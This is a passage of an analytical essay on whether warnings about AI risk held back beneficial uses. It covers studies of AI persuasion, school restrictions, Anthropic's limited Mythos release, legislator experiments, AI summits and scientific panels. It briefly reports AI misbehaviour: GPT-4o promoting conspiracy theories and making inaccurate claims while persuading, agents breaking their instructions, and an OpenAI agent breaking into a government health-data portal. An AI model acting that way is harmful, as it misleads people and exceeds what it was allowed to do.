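Researchers also measured what persuasive AI could do if misused. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain talked with one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues.

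Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, more than a third of the effect remained. Tailoring arguments to the individual, one of the main fears of 2023, added less than half a percentage point on average. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked much better, and a model told to concentrate on facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as possible.

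Accuracy suffered, however. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to rely on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16%. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not change more minds. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims so quickly.

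This matters for the beneficial use as well, because a debunking chatbot tuned only for persuasion might correct a conspiracy theory with other falsehoods.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the original debunking study by the same team, tested whether a model could also strengthen belief in conspiracies. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had a model argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in three of the four experiments.

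| Version of GPT-4o | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without an instruction to be truthful, the model misled people about as effectively as it informed them, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference. Adding that instruction removed roughly two thirds of the harmful effect and kept most of the useful one. A propagandist would leave the instruction out, but companies can build similar limits into their models, and a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start.

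People's trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and slightly more after the misleading kind. Using a chatbot to talk people out of a conspiracy theory may therefore make them more susceptible to a later chatbot that promotes one.

### Did the alarm displace the debunkers?

Alarm apparently did not crowd out interest in the benefits among researchers. Often the same people study both the benefits and the risks. David Rand worked on both of Costello's studies and on the large British one, and Christopher Summerfield worked on the Habermas Machine and the British study. Work on debunking also continued, although the order of publication, with benefits in 2024 and risks in 2025 and 2026, could suggest a drift towards risk. Retraction Watch notes that the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave the 2024 debunking paper a major prize in February 2026, which would have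 been unlikely if the field had lost interest in benefits.

The risk research also helped the beneficial use directly. An election office considering a debunking chatbot would want to know that telling the chatbot to be accurate does little to reduce its persuasiveness, and this finding comes from an experiment on deceiving people.

If something is holding these tools back, it is more likely the difficulty of reaching people, which also kept the predictions about elections from coming true. Researchers recruited everyone in these experiments to have a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up a demanding political discussion with a machine in ordinary life. A believer in a conspiracy theory would have to choose to spend eight minutes being contradicted. Anyone who dismisses the fears because of this difficulty should discount the hopes by a similar amount.

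Alarm could still prevent such a tool from being used in public, an effect the experiments cannot measure. A health service or electoral commission, for example, might refuse to run any chatbot that argues with citizens, however accurate, because it sounds like manipulation.

### Schools

In schools, caution has directly blocked beneficial uses. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (Education Week, September 2026) reports that the two largest school districts in the United States announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles declared a moratorium for all students. Restrictions this broad stop students from asking AI to explain fractions as well as from asking it to write their essays.

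Academic alarm was probably not the main cause. New York first blocked ChatGPT on its school networks in January 2023, about five weeks after its release, when academics had hardly begun to study it. The city lifted the block that May. Much of the research published afterwards was encouraging, partly because of publication bias, so a superintendent who took it at face value would have had reason to buy chatbots.

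Cheating, complaints from parents and news stories about chatbots harming children are more obvious reasons than academic writing for a school district to restrict AI. Academics may have contributed indirectly, for instance by publishing studies on lost skills that journalists then quote. But the timing of the first ban suggests that school officials can become nervous about AI without any academic literature on its risks.

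The districts could not have learned much from the literature anyway. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026) reports that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52, about 3%, that could test cause and effect. In those studies, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

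An average can hide that difference between uses. Suppose half of a class uses a chatbot for explanations and gains five points on the next exam, while the other half lets it do the homework and loses five. A study that grouped both under "AI use" would find no average effect. Enthusiasts and critics could each point to real pupils who fit their case, and a ban would lower the first half's scores by five points and raise the second half's by the same amount.

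Weak evidence looks like a bigger problem here than excessive alarm. The restrictions count as underuse only if the tools do good, and nobody has shown that for most of them. The evidence for lasting harm is also weak. Given this uncertainty, a district can reasonably start cautiously with young children because it can allow the tools later, although if the tools turn out to work, the current pupils will have missed the benefits that year.

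A temporary restriction could at least produce some of the missing evidence. If Los Angeles ended its moratorium in randomly chosen schools first, it could compare their exam results with those of the schools still waiting. The comparison would be imperfect because pupils can use chatbots at home. Home use also weakens the case for the restrictions, since a school that bans chatbots gives up its chance to steer pupils towards using them for explanations rather than finished essays.

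### Software security

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it generally, citing a leap in its ability to hack. Instead it gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software.

It matters who gets the tool first, because a flaw in a program stays dangerous until somebody repairs it and users install the repair, which takes time. If defenders get a powerful tool first, they can use that time to fix what it finds. If everyone gets it on the same day, defenders have to fix the flaws before attackers exploit them. The model's skill at hacking was therefore the reason both for the warning and for giving defenders a head start with it.

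In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

That combination is awkward for Project Glasswing, because defenders first need to find flaws, and only then can they use exploitation to learn which ones are serious. In June, therefore, the public evidence supported the warning better than it supported the protective use. Showing that the programme worked would require a different measure, such as the number of serious flaws that participants repaired before anyone else would have discovered them.

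The restriction also delayed uses outside security. Claude Mythos Preview was a general model, so anyone who wanted it for medical research or translation had to wait, as did software projects that Anthropic had not selected. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The two-month delay crowded out beneficial uses to a small extent, and some people with legitimate questions about security may still get the weaker model's answer.

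This warning came from the company selling the product and also served as advertising, so an outside review was useful. Anthropic could also act on its own warning without convincing anyone else. An academic who publishes a warning can't control whether readers respond with a careful trial, a ban or no action.

### When caution and benefit compete

In these cases, whether the people acting on the warning could separate the good use from the bad one mattered more than how frightening the warning was. Costello and colleagues separated them with an extra instruction to the model. Anthropic did it more crudely, by choosing who got access. Where the two uses are easy to separate, risk and benefit behave like complements, because people who learn about the danger also learn how to keep the useful part. The school districts applied one rule to both uses. Under a rule like that, risk and benefit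 are substitutes, because any added protection also removes some of the benefit.

However, schools have a harder job than Anthropic did. A company can check who its customers are, but a teacher with thirty pupils cannot easily see whether a chatbot is explaining the homework or doing it. Software that explains the homework but won't write the essay would make the two uses easier to separate, and designing it would require research on both the harm and the benefit.

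Three hand-picked cases cannot show how often each pattern occurs, and the selection probably favours complements, because each case involves a beneficial use that somebody had already built or studied. If a nervous funder had rejected the proposal for the debunking chatbot, there would have been no paper in Science to describe here. Google DeepMind and Anthropic could also pay for their own projects, which the developers of a sign-language translator or a tool for a welfare office usually cannot. A fairer sample would start with a list of proposed projects and follow all of them, including those that never got funding.

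The cases are also weak evidence about academics in particular, who were one of several groups contributing to the election panic, had at most an indirect part in the school restrictions, and played no obvious role in Anthropic's decision. The outcomes may not last either, since the school restrictions are only about three months old and New York has reversed its policy before.

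## Framing and priorities in government policy

Many public-interest uses of AI need a government's money or permission, so academic warnings could hold them back by influencing just a few hundred officials. The best causal evidence on how officials respond to different accounts of AI comes from an experiment on American state legislators.

### What legislators click on

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, randomly assigning six versions of the email. Some versions told a story, some gave expert information, and the control versions only described the think tank. Each version also framed AI policy as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. One story was about rivalry with China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested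 because of a facial-recognition error. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to a control email, about 134 would have responded to a story. Legislators engaged equally with the two frames. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, add that this was true of both parties. They had expected more engagement with the economic frame because policymakers mostly discuss AI as a tool of innovation.

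So legislators will read about the ethics of AI. But neither frame was about what AI could do for people, since the story about losing to China was also a warning. Each office saw only one frame, so the experiment can't show whether a legislator who read about the wrongful arrest had less time afterwards for a proposal to use AI in rural clinics. The emails also went out in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and a click is weak evidence of how a legislator would vote.

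Later research on officials and AI has relied mostly on surveys. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023. Democrats supported regulation more strongly in both years, but Republican support grew to a majority between the surveys. ChatGPT's release, the news coverage of it and the extinction statement all came in that period, so the surveys can't separate their effects. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* uses a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of laws in three states to examine how an issue that once looked bipartisan might divide the parties.

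An older experiment, not about AI, gives some support to the worry about negativity. Helfer and Van Aelst (2020) showed fictional news reports to Dutch and Swiss politicians and found that they reacted more to negative coverage. Presenting the information as investigative reporting made no such difference. If politicians respond to AI papers in the same way, a paper about a harmful system may get more attention in a parliament than an equally good paper about a useful one.

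Public concern seems to be a weak way to get ethical warnings about AI through to policymakers, at least in Washington. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined whether public discussion of AI predicted what federal policymakers later said about it. It did for AI in general and for economics, but public discussion of ethics did not lead policymakers to say more about ethics.

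### Four summits

Governments' priorities on AI are easier to track than what officials read, because governments have published what they agreed at a series of international AI summits.

| Summit | Endorsed by | Emphasis of the main text |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Risks from the most capable models |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
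| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Access, growth and social good |

Britain convened the first summit to agree on next steps for the safe development of "frontier" AI, according to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which the United States and China were among those to agree, opens with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI and mentions health, education, food security and science. It then warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The agenda at the end has two items, building a shared understanding of the risks and developing policies to deal with them, and there is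 no matching agenda for the opportunities.

That changed within seven months. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects the summit's three texts. Leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and ministers gave six numbered paragraphs to safety, four to innovation and three to inclusivity. The ministers discussed chemical weapons and systems that evade human oversight, but they also wanted to give universities and small firms better access to AI and to use it in welfare, education and healthcare. The turn towards opportunity began before Donald Trump returned to office.

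The turn was much sharper at the Paris summit. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety", and The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: keeping American AI the global gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making its growth good for workers. Vance also said he did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window", a qualification that Hodges (2025) reports approvingly in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

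Vance's speech rebuked European regulators, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported, but his French host, Emmanuel Macron, also wanted an upbeat summit. Macron promoted an optimistic vision of AI that emphasized innovation and investment, and Vance endorsed that emphasis, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025).

Business Standard (2025) reports that the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. One of Britain's stated reasons was that the text did not deal properly with national security. By that account, the British government wanted the statement to say more about one kind of risk, so its refusal was not simply a rejection of caution.

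The Indian government's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) drops the language of risk. It does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "harm", though it has a section on secure and trusted AI. The rest is about affordable access, scientific research, skills, economic growth and energy efficiency. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) notes that China and every G7 member, including the United States and Britain, endorsed it.

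Governments had stopped talking about risk, and this summit came closer than any other to a programme for empowering uses, but the signatories committed themselves to very little. They "take note" of a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful applications that other countries could copy, and a network of scientific institutions. All three are voluntary, and the declaration promises no money for them. A minister who wanted to fund a translator for a neglected language would find encouragement in the text but no funding.

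### Plans, laws and a change of name

National policies moved in the same direction. In January 2025 the British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, with 50 recommendations from the technology investor Matt Clifford, who had earlier worked on AI risks as the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit. He recommended more public computing power and trials of AI in public services, and wanted the government to keep supporting its AI Safety Institute.

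The government kept the institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute a few days after the Paris summit. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than on bias or freedom of speech. Critics who think alarm about extinction draws attention away from bias could reasonably cite this decision. But it is poor evidence that alarm draws attention away from AI's benefits, since the same government had just adopted a plan to promote them.

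The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 presented AI as a race for global dominance. It called for removing regulations and deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. But it also recommended research on interpretability and control, tests of leading models for threats to national security, and more spending on biosecurity. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want stronger regulation, attribute this sort of policy to lobbying by technology companies, the administration's own outlook, and too little opposing pressure from the public.

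One passage of the American plan deals directly with underuse. The administration complains that sectors such as healthcare have been slow to adopt AI, and it blames distrust of the technology, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. Academic alarm could add to the distrust. But someone has to study the risks before anyone can write those standards, so less research on risk could easily slow adoption further.

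Comparisons of national AI strategies suggest that governments were attracted to AI's opportunities well before 2025. In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach studied the strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that all four governments described AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, invoked international competition, and then offered their own leadership as the way to seize the opportunities. Bareis and Katzenbach read the documents closely but did not count positive and negative statements, so their study can't show the ratio between them. Still, governments that regard a technology as inevitable are unlikely to give it up because academics criticize it.

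The European Union's AI Act shows how official caution could keep useful tools off the market. The Act puts special duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants, marking exams and diagnosing disease. A small company with a good diagnostic tool would have to document and test it to the required standard before selling it, and might give up. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The delay helps that company, but it leaves hospitals with less assurance that the tool works and job applicants with less protection from biased screening software. The postponement went ahead despite years of papers on algorithmic bias, the most popular subject in the ethics literature.

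The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of real people. European legislators were therefore relaxing some rules while tightening others, and rating their policy on a single scale from "cautious" to "enthusiastic" would hide both changes.

The US administration, which had dismissed hand-wringing about AI, began to ask for safeguards. In September 2026, AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments cover how companies run themselves and do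 not prohibit any use of AI by schools or clinics, although companies could pass on the cost of complying.

### Two scientific mandates

Governments have also commissioned two scientific assessments of AI with different mandates. The first, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, began after the Bletchley summit. The UK government's page for the interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, describes it as a science-based account of the safety of advanced AI systems. The full edition, renamed the International AI Safety Report, followed in January 2025. It is one-sided by design because its purpose is to assess risks and ways of reducing them.

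The governments themselves asked for an assessment limited to risk. At Seoul, ministers welcomed the interim report and resolved to support further "evidence-based reports on AI risk". The scientists followed those instructions, so their leaving out tutoring programs did not show bias. The report also did not make its sponsors pessimistic about AI. Its second full edition came out in February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit, whose declaration did not include the word "risk".

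The other assessment has a wider mandate. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to assess the opportunities of AI as well as its risks and impacts, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) promises a "balanced" analysis, meaning one that evaluates data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism. This doesn't require giving opportunities and risks equal space, since a balanced report would lean one way if the evidence did.

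The wider mandate clearly led the panel to include material that would be out of place in a report on safety. The panel describes AlphaFold, a system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and is used by over three million researchers. It also cites a screening programme in India that used AI to check more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. The programme saved thousands of people from preventable blindness because an existing care network made sure patients got follow-up treatment.

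The panel's overall tone is still rather worried. Only one of its eight headline findings is mainly about benefits, and even that one is about the conditions AI needs to be useful. Other findings cover the speed of AI progress, the few companies that control it, autonomous agents and damage to a shared sense of reality. The panel says in its executive summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

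Two more headline findings are partly about people who get too little from AI. The panel notes that developers serve only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages, although over 1,000 now have the basis for meaningful inclusion. The panel's explanations for such gaps have little to do with fear. For example, teachers who do not use AI most often cite a lack of knowledge and skills as the barrier. Other obstacles to adoption include high costs, poor data, uncertainty about risks and returns, and the difficulty of finding a use worth paying for. Alarm could add to the uncertainty about risks, but would not explain the other obstacles.

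Publicity for the report stressed the dangers more. The United Nations (2026) opened its press release with a warning that safeguards could not keep up with AI's capabilities. Bengio's statement was about catastrophic harm. Ressa said that on the present course humanity would "fail to realize the gains" that AI promises, which treats the risks as a threat to the benefits. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres praised the "extraordinary promise" of AI for health, hunger, learning and climate before turning to the harms (United Nations, 2026). But according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the key takeaways he later named were the speed of AI development, the concentration of power and the persuasiveness of AI-enabled falsehoods.

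The two assessments' mandates don't fully explain their differences or similarities. Bengio has led both, and the UN panel published later, with far more evidence of AI agents breaking their instructions. Its report is preliminary, and the first comprehensive one is due in 2027. For now, the comparison suggests that when scientists are asked about benefits, they include more of them in the report, but they and the officials who present their work still put the dangers first.

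### Did existential-risk thinking capture policy?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue in *AI going rogue?* that stories of catastrophic AI are already shaping policy and drawing regulators away from present harms. They point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. A year later the Commission made Bengio chair of a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. They also cite SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, and technology billionaires' closeness to Trump and Vance.

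The European examples are good evidence that policymakers took up the warning. Von der Leyen used the campaigners' own words, and a chair can influence what goes into a code. But she still promoted the technology in the same speech, offering European start-ups access to the EU's supercomputers to train AI models.

The evidence from California is mixed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but the next year he signed SB 53, a narrower law that makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, so risk-focused arguments did eventually produce legislation. Both bills also provided for work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give researchers resources that usually only large companies can afford. SB 1047, which Bareis and colleagues call "distinctly alarmist," therefore included a plan for public-interest research, and the veto stopped both the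 bill and the plan.

The American examples are much weaker. Bareis and colleagues write that Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of policymaking. Yet they describe Andreessen as an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to advance faster, and Vance said in Paris that the previous summits had focused too much on safety. If those investors influenced Vance, they probably moved him away from the existential-risk agenda. Elon Musk has warned about extinction for years, but his alliance with Trump does not show that Trump adopted the warning.

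Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk and found many bold claims with little support, including some that relied on machines becoming conscious. This is a serious criticism of those papers, but it can't show that any official acted on them. Bareis and colleagues also cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, so officials may well have got their ideas about extinction outside journals.

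Direct lobbying is a more visible route. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes a campaign that took warnings about superintelligence to British politicians and won more than 100 supporters from several parties. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the group started with no parliamentary contacts and had about three people working directly on British parliamentary advocacy. Two debates in the House of Lords followed, and the group helped to draft an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, which MPs proposed in March 2026. Parliamentary time is limited, so the debates must have displaced other business, but there is no sign that they displaced a debate on useful applications of AI.

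Even if Bareis and colleagues are right about the extent of the influence, their complaint is that it takes attention away from monopoly power and the policing of vulnerable groups. The agenda they prefer would do little to satisfy someone who thinks academics neglect the good that AI could do.

### Industry, rivalry and events

The timing of the policy changes fits poorly with the idea that academic alarm sets the agenda. Between 2023 and 2025, safety research grew fast, but governments went from a summit about safety to one about action, and were preparing one about impact. Academic influence may take years to appear, and the researchers whose worries shaped the Bletchley summit had been writing since long before ChatGPT. But any influence from academic alarm was too weak to stop governments from embracing AI in 2025.

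Industry had an obvious interest in that change. Michael Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed Vance's speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" that matched the Chamber's goals. Politicians and businesses can want the same thing for separate reasons, so the Chamber's approval does not prove that it caused the speech. Companies also do not always push for less talk of danger. Several of their leaders signed the extinction statement in 2023, and six companies have now agreed to hire auditors.

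Competition between countries explains, as lobbying alone does not, why governments as different as those of France, Britain, India and the United States changed their emphasis at about the same time. None wanted to lose investment or technical leadership to the others. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that India used the summit to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for securing semiconductor supplies and countering Chinese AI efforts. Rivalry also influences which opportunities governments pursue. Vance said that the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories. Those may eventually support a tutoring program, but nobody builds them for that purpose. Most of what politicians call "AI opportunity" is not an empowering use by the definition used here.

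Elections and constituents also affect government priorities. Trump's return to the White House is the simplest explanation for the abrupt change in American policy between the Seoul and Paris AI summits. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), which was not specifically about AI, found that state legislators respond to both local constituents and national politicians, and especially to politically engaged partisans in their own states. A professor who wants to influence a state legislature may have to persuade those partisans first.

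Events probably explain more of the tightening in 2026 than academic papers do. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health-data portal in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach gave the government a reason to act regardless of any papers on AI safety. The school restrictions also followed problems officials could see for themselves, such as cheating.

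Academics can still influence what a government does after an incident. An angry minister needs a proposal within weeks and usually takes one that someone has already developed. In July 2026, for example, the UN panel complained that developers largely designed their own safety tests, and contrasted this with the independent assessment of medicines and aircraft. Two months later, companies were signing the White House accord, which outside auditors helped carry out. There is no evidence that the panel's report caused this, and the idea of independent audits is much older. But such research may help a government choose an audit over a ban, which would allow an audited medical tool to stay in use.

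The events of 2025 also allow a rough test of whether official worry about risk had been crowding out attention to empowering uses. If it had, those uses should have gained attention when the worry receded. Britain did plan more trials of AI in public services, and the New Delhi signatories wrote at length about access and skills. But Britain's plan was also meant to promote economic growth, the New Delhi text came with no funding, and the American plan was mainly about winning a race. A sign-language translator that could not get public funding in 2023 would probably still have lacked it in 2026.
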